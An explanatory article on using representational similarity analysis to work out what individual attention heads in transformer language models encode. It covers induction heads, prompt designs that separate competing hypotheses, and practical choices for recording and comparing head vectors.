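# Representational similarity analysis of attention heads in transformer circuits

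## Attention heads, circuits and the idea of comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for working out what information a part of a brain or artificial neural network encodes. A researcher records that part's activity for a set of inputs, measures how similar the activity is for each pair of inputs, and asks which hypothesis about the encoded information would predict those similarities. If a brain region responds almost identically to any two faces but differently to a face and a house, the researcher can tell that it distinguishes faces from houses without knowing what each cell does.

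Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain recordings with computer models. Researchers later applied it to language models, and then to single attention heads, the small parallel units that move information between words inside a transformer (the type of network behind most large language models). Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, and each one handles vectors of 128 numbers that a person can't understand just by reading them. RSA offers a way to describe what such a vector represents without interpreting each number.

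### What an attention head computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Before the first layer, each vector represents only its own token. Each layer then reads from the vectors and adds something to them, until the vector at the last position holds enough information for the model to predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. All layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

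A typical layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms each position separately. So the heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. To produce its output there, a head first multiplies the stream by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

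The query $q_i$ comes from the current position, while the keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ come from every position up to and including the current one. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then averages the values with these weights and applies a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

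$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Researchers call both $r_i$ and $h_i$ the head output, which causes some confusion. The output projection maps $r_i$, which is short (often 64 or 128 numbers), to $h_i$, which is as wide as the stream.

This structure is usually hard to see in transformer code, which stacks the $r_i$ of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's $r_i$ by its own block, and adding the results. This equivalence lets us speak of the contribution of a single head.

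The formulas also split the head's work into two parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from them and what it writes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this split with a small model that has attention heads but no perceptrons. If all the attention patterns from one run are saved and held fixed in a second run, the final scores become a linear function of the input tokens.

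### Circuits and roles

A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one common way to represent a circuit as a graph, with heads and neurons as nodes and their interactions as edges. A head's role is what it contributes to the circuit, described by the information it reads and writes.

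The best-known example of a circuit needs only two heads. Suppose a text begins "Marlow opened the gate" and later repeats the name "Marlow". Without other clues, "opened" is a good guess for the next word. A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that earlier token's identity into the residual stream. At "opened", the stream then holds both the token itself and the fact that "Marlow" preceded it. A head in a later layer uses that fact. At the second "Marlow", its query matches the key of a position preceded by "Marlow", so it attends to "opened" and writes a vector that makes "opened" more likely as the next token.

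The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies each token's identity to the next position. The later head, called an induction head, reads the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and writes a vector that promotes that token. Neither head could do this alone, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned the description into a test that works on models of any size. The model receives a sequence of random tokens, followed by the same sequence again. On this input, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, statistics about ordinary English can't help. Olsson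 and colleagues argue that such heads may account for most of a model's ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. Their evidence is causal for small models, where removing the heads greatly reduced that ability, and mostly correlational for large ones.

### What an attention pattern leaves open

Attention patterns are easy to plot, and for induction heads the plot is more or less enough to identify a head's role. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) identifies these heads by prefix matching alone, a property of the attention pattern, and finds that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some as high as 0.98. Leaving out a test for copying is reasonable because copying is so common that it hardly distinguishes one head from another. In one single-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined,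 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy.

In general, comparing attention patterns doesn't establish that two heads do the same thing. The pattern depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but what the head writes depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, so two heads with identical patterns can write opposite things. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give an example from GPT2-Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In their task, Matthew and Robert spend time at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model should name Matthew. Several heads attend to a name and promote it, but one attends to the second mention of Robert and lowers the score of "Robert" as the next word. By their measure, it was the most important head acting directly on the answer. Someone who saw only its attention pattern would probably have thought it promoted the wrong name.

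An attention head can also have large weights, which appear as bright spots in a plot, while moving almost no information. Elhage and colleagues note that a head with nothing to match often attends to some default token, such as the first one, whose value vector is close to zero.

A less obvious problem is that a position in the residual stream holds more than its own token. The position at "opened" also held the identity of the preceding name, and in a deep model many earlier components will have added to it. A head that attends strongly to "opened" might take the word itself, the preceding name, or the word's place in the text. The attention pattern could be the same in each case, so one has to examine the head's output vector to tell them apart.

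### Comparing similarities instead of vectors

Neuroscientists had faced a similar problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models of vision against brain recordings. Scanners measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. No artificial unit in a model corresponds to a particular voxel, so subtracting the model's activity values from the brain recordings would be meaningless. The same problem arises when comparing recordings from two people, or from a person and a monkey.

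Representational similarity analysis compares tables of dissimilarities rather than the activity patterns themselves. Researchers show both systems the same images. For each system, they measure how different the responses are for every pair of images and arrange the results in a matrix whose rows and columns are the images. The two matrices have the same rows and columns however many units each system has, so an ordinary correlation can measure how similar they are. According to *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), the matrix shows which distinctions between stimuli are reflected in the neural code and which are not.

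Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate this with earlier recordings of people looking at faces and houses. The early visual cortex responded differently to all images that differed physically. The fusiform face area, further along the visual pathway, distinguished faces from houses. A region further forward distinguished individual faces, even ones that looked alike. These differences in response to the same pictures suggest that the three regions have different functions. Researchers who apply RSA to attention heads hope to distinguish the heads' functions in the same way.

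The matrix also gives more detail than the common alternative, a yes-or-no test of whether a classifier trained on the activity can tell two classes apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit observe that a classifier can succeed on many different arrangements of the same items, including some in which the classes form no clusters.

### A worked example

Imagine a head whose output before the output projection has three numbers instead of 128. A researcher writes four prompts, each of which repeats a name, and records the output at the second occurrence. In prompts 1 and 2 the word "opened" followed the name the first time; in prompts 3 and 4 it was "sang". The first occurrence stands early in prompts 1 and 3 and late in prompts 2 and 4. The recorded vectors are:

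- prompt 1 ("opened", early): (2, 2, 1)
- prompt 2 ("opened", late): (2, 1, 2)
- prompt 3 ("sang", early): (−1, 2, 2)
- prompt 4 ("sang", late): (−2, 2, 1)

For the similarity of two vectors take the cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. All four vectors have length 3, so the divisor is always 9. Prompts 1 and 2 have the dot product 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and 8/9 is 0.89. The other pairs work the same way and fill the similarity matrix:

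| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| **2** | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| **3** | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| **4** | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The matrix has sixteen cells but much less information than that. The diagonal compares each vector with itself and is always 1. The lower half mirrors the upper half. What remains is one number for each pair of different prompts, and $n$ prompts make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, here six. (Neuroscientists usually tabulate dissimilarity instead. With the measure that Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*, describes, one minus the correlation, identical patterns get 0, unrelated ones 1 and opposite ones 2, so that the diagonal holds zeros.)

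Now take two hypotheses. If the head writes the word that followed the name, prompts with the same word should look alike. If it writes the place where that word stood, prompts with the same place should look alike. Each hypothesis yields a predicted matrix, the one the head would show if the hypothesis were true, with 1 for pairs that should match and 0 for the rest:

| Pair | Measured similarity | Predicted: word | Predicted: place |
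|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the measured column and a predicted column. It is 0.88 for the word and −0.50 for the place, so the word account fits much better. Four prompts provide very little evidence, though, because four items can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and a random choice among the three would give the best match a third of the time.

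The same example shows why the method doesn't require matching units between heads. Suppose a second head produces, for the same prompts, the vectors (2, 1, −2), (1, 2, −2), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2). These are the first head's vectors with the numbers moved round one place and one sign flipped. Comparing the two heads directly, prompt by prompt, gives cosines of 0.44, 0, 0.44 and 0, which suggest a weak relationship at best. But their similarity matrices are identical, because both heads separate the prompts in the same way, only along different axes.

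Before the output projection, each head has its own set of axes, so the third number in one head's output has no fixed relation to the third number in another's. After the projection, all heads write into the same residual stream, so their outputs can be compared directly. But Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily write into completely separate subspaces. Two such heads would look unrelated in a direct comparison even if they carried the same information.

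### History: from neuroscience to language models

Some of the groundwork for RSA came from Laakso and Cottrell, who in 2000 compared small neural networks by correlating the distances between activations within each, as Kriegeskorte recounts. The 2008 paper named the method and provided its tools. An influential early application, described in the review *Representational maps in the brain*, compared scans of human visual cortex with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. RSA reached research on language models about a decade later. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating Neural and Symbolic Representations of Language*, used it to compare a network's activations with syntax trees, which can be compared with one another but have no natural form as vectors. In the same year Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, in *Blackbox Meets Blackbox*, compared language models with each other and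 with brain scans. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, asked whether the vector for a pronoun in Google's language model BERT reflects the noun it refers to. These studies used the vectors of whole words or sentences, and later work applied RSA to single attention heads.

### Patching and ablation

A high RSA score indicates that certain distinctions are present in a head's output, but not that any later component uses them. To test that, researchers change the output in one of two standard ways and observe the effect on the model's prediction.

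Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. For example, a researcher can pair the prompt in which Marlow opened the gate with a second prompt in which he painted it. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves the induction head's output at the last "Marlow", then runs the first prompt with the saved vector in place of the head's own output, while the rest of the network runs as usual. If the prediction shifts from "opened" towards "painted", the head's output affects the answer, and the size of the shift measures how much. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats patching as a case of a more general operation, which fixes a variable to the value it would have had under a different input.

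Ablation removes an attention head's contribution. The experimenter sets the head's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model does.

Neither operation shows what information the head encodes. The patch between "opened" and "painted" shows that the head's output differs between the two prompts in a way that affects the answer. Longer, messier prompts differ in many ways at once, so a large effect doesn't show which difference the head encodes. RSA describes what an activation encodes, which complements interventions that show whether the model uses that information.

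Merullo and colleagues found heads for which the two questions have different answers. In the task with Matthew and Robert, certain "inhibition" heads write a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name. The same heads stay active in a second task, where the prompt lists objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. There they attend to the colour words, which is sensible, but write a signal against right and wrong answers alike. When Merullo and colleagues patched other activations into these heads, the model's preference for the correct colour got slightly stronger, by about 1 to 3%. Patching therefore showed that the heads slightly hindered the task, although a description of their signal would have made them look like a working part of the circuit.

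As Geiger and colleagues stress, researchers can measure and set every internal variable in an artificial network exactly, so they can directly test a claim about a head's role. Brain researchers can seldom do this. Studies have combined RSA and interventions in both orders. In work on a circuit for abstract rules, researchers first used patching to find the heads that mattered, then used RSA to describe them. In work on concepts that stay the same across prompt formats, they used RSA to pick out the heads and then ran interventions.

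## Choosing prompts that separate competing hypotheses

A high RSA score is weak evidence for a hypothesis if a rival hypothesis predicts the same similarity matrix for the chosen prompts. Researchers can check for this before they run the model, because each predicted matrix depends only on the prompts and the hypothesis.

### From a claim to a predicted matrix

A testable claim names the information a head writes and the token position where it writes it. Pairs of prompts in which that information is the same get a 1 and the rest get a 0, as in the example with "opened" and "sang".

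Two hypotheses that sort the prompts into the same groups predict the same matrix. Suppose a researcher writes all the antonym prompts in English and all the synonym prompts in French. A head that responds only to the language would get a perfect score for distinguishing antonyms from synonyms, and adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help.

Most overlaps are partial, and the correlation between the two predicted matrices measures them. Let $p$ be the share of pairs that get a 1 under one hypothesis, $q$ the share under the other, and $j$ the share that get a 1 under both. Then

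$$r = \frac{j - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

A set of prompts can be judged by the score that a head would get on one hypothesis if it fitted the other perfectly. If this score is 1, the prompts can't separate the hypotheses. If it is near 0, a good fit to one hypothesis doesn't by itself produce a high score on the other.

### A variable or a token

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3.1 70B completes simple patterns. Each prompt contains two finished examples of a rule and an unfinished third. Under the rule ABA, the third token of an example repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on familiar associations between words, but it still answers correctly 95% of the time.

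A head that helps with this task might represent the token that should come next, or it might represent the variable, meaning the role (A or B) which that token plays in the pattern. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues made four prompts from every set of tokens. With invented tokens, one such set looks like this:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Unfinished | Rule | Next variable | Answer |
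|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sun pen sun | jar oak jar | map tie | ABA | A | map |
| 2 | sun pen sun | jar oak jar | tie map | ABA | A | tie |
| 3 | pen sun sun | oak jar jar | tie map | ABB | B | map |
| 4 | pen sun sun | oak jar jar | map tie | ABB | B | tie |

In the real prompts a caret separates the tokens, and another caret ends the prompt. That last caret is the final position, where the model has to produce its answer. If a head writes the next variable there, prompts 1 and 2 should look alike, and so should prompts 3 and 4. If it writes the answer token, the two "map" prompts should look alike, and so should the two "tie" prompts. The predicted matrices, with rows and columns in the order of the table, are:

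$$\text{same variable: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{same token: } \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each hypothesis assigns a 1 to two of the six pairs, and no pair gets a 1 from both. So $p = q = 1/3$ and $j = 0$, and the correlation between the hypotheses is $(-1/9)/(2/9) = -0.5$. A head that encoded the variable perfectly would score 1 on the variable hypothesis and −0.5 on the token hypothesis.

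Both hypotheses assign a 0 to the pair of prompts 1 and 4 and to the pair of prompts 2 and 3. The prompts in each pair have the same word before the last caret, "tie" in one pair and "map" in the other. A head that carried forward the latest word would therefore produce a pattern that matches neither predicted matrix. The four prompts thus separate three hypotheses, one for each way of splitting the prompts into two pairs.

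### From one token set to forty

Yang and colleagues used 40 token sets, which give 160 prompts and 160 × 159 / 2 = 12,720 pairs. Half of the prompts follow ABA and half follow ABB. Each group of 80 prompts contains 3,160 pairs, so 6,320 pairs share a variable. If no answer token appears in more than one set, each set contributes two pairs with the same answer, for a total of 80, and none of these pairs also share a variable.

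The shares are now $p = 0.497$ and $q = 0.0063$, and the correlation between the predicted matrices is −0.08. For prompts built this way, this correlation always equals $-1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. It is now weaker because most pairs come from different token sets, where the answers differ whether or not the variable does.

Those pairs also make the test harder to pass. Within one token set, a head could treat prompts 1 and 2 as alike because their two finished examples are identical. Across sets, it has to treat "sun pen sun" as similar to an example with entirely different tokens.

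In the larger design, however, only 80 of the 12,720 pairs share a token, so noise in the other pairs can outweigh their effect on the score. Suppose one head encodes the variable and another encodes the token equally clearly. In both, matching pairs are on average 0.6 more similar than the rest, and similarities vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variable head would score 0.95 on the variable hypothesis, but the token head would score only 0.43 on the token hypothesis. A head's token score can therefore be lower than its variable score even if it separates tokens just as well, so comparing the two scores directly doesn't show which signal is stronger.

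The four prompts also leave one ambiguity at the final position. The correct answer is variable A for both ABA prompts and variable B for both ABB prompts, so a head that writes the rule and a head that writes the next variable would give identical matrices. Descriptions of similar results reflect this ambiguity, with Yang and colleagues referring to abstract variables. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on a version of the task and describe the heads they found as encoding abstract rules. Adding rules such as AABA and ABBA, which differ but both end in A, could separate the two accounts.

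### The same prompts at an earlier position

For some heads in early layers, Yang and colleagues took the measurement at the third item of each finished example. In the invented set, the third item of the first example is "sun" in all four prompts, but it stands for A in prompts 1 and 2 and for B in prompts 3 and 4.

The token hypothesis now predicts a similarity of 1 for every pair within a token set, so its predictions don't vary within a set and no correlation can be computed there. A head that writes only the identity of the current token would give the same output for all four prompts, so any difference between the outputs must come from the rest of the example. Across 40 sets, 240 pairs now share a token, and 80 of those also share the variable. The correlation between the predicted matrices is −0.05.

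Prompts 1 and 2 differ only in the unfinished example, which comes later, where the head can't attend to it, so the head's outputs for these two prompts must be identical. The same is true of prompts 3 and 4. Within one token set, any head whose output differs at all between ABA and ABB would therefore match the variable matrix perfectly. Only the 12,480 pairs that join different token sets test whether the head responds to the pattern in the same way when the words change.

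Li and Webb also kept the third token fixed while they changed the rule, so that patching at that position would test for a role rather than a word. They found an effect at the final position too, but point out that it's ambiguous because their prompts end on a word that differed between the two runs. Yang and colleagues' prompts avoid this problem by ending with a caret, so the final token is always the same.

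### When two hypotheses predict the same matrix

Sometimes a family of prompts can't separate two hypotheses, and the researcher needs a new task. Yang and colleagues had this problem with the queries and keys of certain middle-layer heads that predict the next variable from the finished examples.

They had two hypotheses about what these queries and keys encode. The vectors might hold the preceding variable, much as the key in an ordinary induction head holds the identity of the preceding token. Or they might hold the position within the example (first, second, third). A head that has access only to the preceding variable can learn what tends to follow A or B, but it can't handle a rule in which A is followed by different things at different positions.

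ABA and ABB prompts can't separate a hypothesis about position from one about the preceding variable. Under both rules, the second item always follows an A and the third always follows a B, so sorting items by position gives the same groups as sorting by the preceding variable.

Yang and colleagues switched to three rules of length four, AABA, ABCB and ABCC, and compared the vectors at the third and fourth items:

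| Rule | Item | Position | Preceding variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABA | B | third | A |
| AABA | A | fourth | B |
| ABCB | C | third | B |
| ABCB | B | fourth | C |
| ABCC | C | third | B |
| ABCC | C | fourth | C |

These six cases make 15 pairs. Six pairs share a position, four share a preceding variable, and two share both, which gives a correlation of 0.12 between the predicted matrices. Only the rule AABA separates the hypotheses, because under ABCB and ABCC the third item always follows B and the fourth always follows C. AABA puts an A before the third item and a B before the fourth. In AABA, A is also followed once by A and once by B. Position fit better than preceding variable.

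The table names variables in order of first appearance, so the first token of every example is A. Whether the B of AABA is "the same variable" as the B of ABCB is part of the hypothesis. Naming variables differently, for instance by how often they occur, would give a different predicted matrix for the same prompts.

### Comparing positions within a prompt

In the length-four test, each row of the similarity matrix represents a prompt and a position in it. Specifying the position is often necessary because a head's queries come from a different position than the keys and values it reads. For heads measured at the third item, Yang and colleagues therefore compared queries and outputs at that item, and keys and values at the first two items.

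Comparing positions brings new confounds. In an ABA or ABB example, the first item is always A and the second always B, so the variable and the position again predict the same matrix for those two items. This does little to weaken Yang and colleagues' account, since they expected the values to encode relative position and argue that a later item's variable can be worked out from it. But a good match at these two items isn't separate evidence that the values encode anything more abstract than position in the example.

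The choice of token position can also change which hypothesis fits best, so a claim that a layer or head encodes location is incomplete unless it names the position. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave a vision-language model a picture of six objects in a two-by-three grid and a caption describing five of them. The model had to describe the sixth. They built one predicted similarity matrix from the objects' locations and another from their colours and shapes, then compared both with the residual stream at every layer. At the end of the caption, the location matrix fitted best at layer 19 and the feature matrix fitted best in later layers. At the words describing the objects already listed, the feature matrix fitted best in earlier layers than the location matrix did.

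The matrix can even come from a single text. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compares a head's outputs at every pair of positions in a passage. For pairs with high similarity, it measures how often they are repetitions of the same token, how far apart they are, and whether they lie in the same sentence, with distances collected over 20,000 text samples. This needs no specially written prompts, but these properties are correlated in ordinary text. Words in the same sentence are usually close together, and neighbouring positions can read from almost the same context, so a head whose outputs are similar within sentences might be responding to the sentence or just to nearness. Testing this would require pairs for which the two explanations predict different similarities, such as the last word of one sentence and the first word of the next.

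### Crossing a concept with its surface form

The four-prompt set separates the competing hypotheses because it pairs every rule with every answer token. Experimenters call this crossing, and it also applies to concepts that can appear in many forms.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for heads that represent a relation between words regardless of the question's format. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (French in the main comparison), and multiple-choice questions in English. An open-ended prompt lists five solved pairs, such as "resistant" and "susceptible", followed by a new word for the model to pair. A multiple-choice prompt gives three solved questions with four lettered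 options each, then a fourth question for the model to answer. There are 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in all.

One predicted matrix marks pairs of prompts that share a concept. A second marks pairs that share a question type (open-ended or multiple-choice), regardless of language. Of the 550,725 pairs, 78,225 share a concept, 305,725 share a question type and 43,225 share both. The correlation between the two matrices is −0.002, so registering only the question type does not raise a head's concept score.

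In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) applied the design to sequences. They used eight patterns such as AAABAAAB, in which the model sees seven symbols and supplies the eighth. They wrote the symbols in three "alphabets" (English words, German words and punctuation-like marks) and asked for the answer in two formats, open-ended or multiple-choice. With 25 items for each combination, they had 1,200 prompts. As controls, they also scored every head against a same-alphabet matrix and a same-format matrix.

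Crossing doesn't fully answer the question of whether a head represents a concept independently of its form, though. Imagine a head that recognises antonyms in English questions and antonyms in multiple-choice questions, but represents them as two unrelated things. It would match the concept matrix for pairs in the same format and miss it for the others. The formula gives the score of an ideal head of this kind:

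| | 7 concepts in 3 formats | 8 patterns in 6 forms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| Pairs | 550,725 | 719,400 |
| Pairs that share the concept or pattern | 78,225 | 89,400 |
| Of these, pairs that also share the exact form | 25,725 | 14,400 |
| Score of a head tied to the form | 0.54 | 0.38 |

So a head can score 0.54 for a concept without representing it similarly in any two formats. Adding formats lowers that score, because a smaller share of the matching pairs then have the same format. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that using several alphabets and formats "does not prove format invariance". A stricter test would use only pairs of prompts in different formats. The imaginary head's representations of two antonym prompts would then be no more similar than its representations of an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. Pinier and colleagues ran a similar follow-up test, correlating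 a head's similarity matrix for the multiple-choice items with its matrix for the open-ended ones.

### Confounds that remain

Token identity needs the most care because it strongly affects what attention heads write. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares pairs of word occurrences that share both the word and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning, or neither. At every layer of all eight models studied, the combined head outputs were more similar for the same word used with two different meanings than for two synonyms. A researcher testing for shared meaning should therefore expect shared words to mask it, and should use different words in every prompt.

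Using new words isn't enough if certain words always play the same role. Li and Webb deliberately built this bias into their training data. In the extreme case, every token appeared only as A or only as B. The trained models still did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But when Li and Webb replaced the average activation for one role with that for the other, the answer almost never changed to the one the opposite rule would give. Without the bias, it did so 98% of the time. The models had learned which tokens belonged to which role. If a set of test prompts had the same flaw, a head that only sorted words into two classes would match the variable matrix. Yang and colleagues' four prompts prevent this by using each token in both roles.

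Prompt length is easier to control. Pinier and colleagues used only words that a given model's tokenizer treats as a single token, both alone and after a space, so that sequences in the same format line up position by position. They also checked that appending the answer added exactly one token and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In Opiełka and colleagues' design, length varies with format. To save computation, they used three solved questions in multiple-choice prompts, compared with five pairs in open-ended prompts. The final token also differs, with an opening bracket in multiple-choice prompts and a colon in open-ended ones. These differences don't favour any one concept, because all seven appear in every format, but a high question-type score could reflect the number of examples, the last token, the list of options or the kind of answer.

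Opiełka and colleagues tested the last of these possibilities. They wrote multiple-choice prompts without letter labels, so the model had to answer with one of the listed words, as in an open-ended question. The summed outputs of the heads that most affect the answer still grouped these prompts by format, so the switch from words to letters cannot be the whole explanation.

Vocabulary is a harder problem in the same design. Past-tense prompts are full of verbs and plural prompts are full of nouns, in every format and language. Even the wrong options in a multiple-choice question come from the same concept's answers, so all four options in a plural question are plurals. For these two concepts, a head that responded only to the kind of word in the prompt could look like a head that represents the relation. Adding a second concept that uses the same nouns, such as one that maps plurals back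 to singulars, would help to distinguish these two kinds of head.

Where no such prompts exist, a researcher can represent the nuisance as its own predicted matrix and remove its effect from the score by partial correlation. This only works if the matrices differ enough, and Pinier and colleagues describe a case where they don't. In five of their eight patterns, the only symbol that appears once among the seven visible ones is also the right answer, like the B in AAABAAA. Some heads attend strongly to this symbol, and people fixate on it too, but those five patterns can't show whether this is because it is rare or because it is the answer. A pattern AAABAAAA, with the same seven visible symbols but the answer A, would distinguish these explanations.

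## Measuring head activations and testing the match

After choosing the prompts, a researcher runs the model on each one, records a vector from every attention head, builds a similarity matrix for each head and correlates it with the predicted matrices. The choices along the way can change the result, and the main studies made different ones:

| | Yang and colleagues | Opiełka and colleagues | Pinier and colleagues |
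|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 160 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| Vectors | queries, keys, values, outputs | outputs | outputs before the projection |
| Position | depends on the kind of head | last token | last token |
| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman | Spearman |

### Step 1: Choose which vector to record

A hypothesis about what a head contributes to a circuit is usually about the head's output, which it passes to the rest of the model.

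The output comes in two versions, $r$ before the output projection and $h$ after it. Their similarities differ because the projection stretches some directions and shrinks others. For prompts $a$ and $b$,

$$h_a \cdot h_b = r_a^\top G\, r_b, \qquad G = W_O^\top W_O$$

The projection preserves every cosine only if $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which training does not enforce. In the first worked example, the head's three-number outputs scored 0.88 for "same word". If the head's projection dropped the first number and kept the other two, the score after the projection would be −0.30, so the projection would have removed the information about the word that the head had gathered.

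So $r$ describes what a head has collected and $h$ describes what it adds to the residual stream. Another reason to prefer $h$ is that it stays the same if we multiply $W_V$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and $W_O$ by $M^{-1}$. The model still computes the same function, but $r$ becomes $Mr$, which can have quite different cosines. Two models that differ only in this way could therefore have different RSA scores when we compare $r$, but not when we compare $h$.

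Pinier and colleagues used $r$, which is easier to collect because the model's code holds the outputs of a layer's heads side by side just before the projection. Summing the outputs of several heads requires $h$, because each head has its own axes before the projection. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied the abstract-rule heads with different numbers of examples in the prompt, and applied the projection before summing the outputs of 29 heads. If only the similarities of $h$ matter, $h$ need not be stored, because the formula above gives its dot products from $r$ and a matrix. In Llama 3.1-8B, $h$ has 4,096 numbers, $r$ has 128, and the matrix is 128 × 128.

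Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. According to Wessel, each layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads with their own queries but only 8 sets of keys and values. The four heads that share a set therefore have identical key and value similarity matrices. This is easy to overlook in TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers, because it copies the shared key and value matrices once per head. A researcher who counts 40 heads whose values encode a variable may have found only 10 distinct sets of values. Head outputs don't have this problem, because each head weights the shared values with its own attention pattern and has its own block of $W_O$.

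A common shortcut for finding the width of a head is to divide the width of the residual stream by the number of heads, but this can also cause mistakes. For Qwen 3-4B it gives 2,560 / 32 = 80, but the heads are 128 numbers wide, so slices of 80 would cut across neighbouring heads. Pinier and colleagues avoid this by dividing the actual width of the projection's input by the number of heads.

### Step 2: Choose the position

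In the abstract-rule task, some late-layer heads fetch the answer token from the unfinished example. Yang and colleagues recorded these heads' queries and outputs at the final caret, where the heads write, and their keys and values at the two items of the unfinished example, one of which is the answer. For the middle-layer heads that predict the next variable, the researchers recorded outputs at the final caret and values at the third item of each finished example.

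Off-by-one errors in the position are easy to make, and the wrong position can still produce a plausible matrix. One common cause is that some models put a special start token before the prompt and others don't. Wessel calculates the position of the final caret, counting from zero, as $b + 6n + 3$, where $n$ is the number of finished examples in the prompt and $b$ is 1 if the model adds a start token and 0 if it doesn't. With two examples, that is position 16 in Llama 3.1-8B and 15 in Qwen 3-4B. The formula assumes that every word is a single token, so Wessel first checks the length of each prompt.

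Position also affects queries and keys directly. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rotate these vectors by angles that depend on the token's position, so that their dot products reflect the distance between tokens. If the measured token is at the same position in every prompt, the rotation is the same for all the vectors and doesn't change their similarities. Otherwise it is usually better to record the vectors before the rotation, because two queries with the same content could differ after it.

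### Step 3: Decide what to average

A researcher can compare a head's outputs for individual prompts, or average the outputs within each condition and compare the averages. Averaging is useful when the data being compared with the head exist only per condition. Pinier and colleagues compared heads with EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from people solving the same eight patterns. The human data formed a single 8 × 8 matrix, so the researchers averaged each head's outputs over the 25 prompts for each pattern.

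They first scaled every vector to length 1, then averaged within each pattern, and took the dot products of the averages without rescaling them. The result is exactly the mean cosine over all pairs of prompts from the two patterns:

$$\bar v_p \cdot \bar v_q = \frac{1}{n_p n_q} \sum_{i \in p} \sum_{j \in q} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Scaling the averages to length 1 as well would change the result. Suppose prompts of the same pattern have a mean cosine of 0.5, and prompts of two different patterns have a mean cosine of 0.4. The formula gives a similarity of 0.4 for these two patterns. Rescaling would raise it to 0.77, because averages of unit vectors that point in different directions are shorter than 1.

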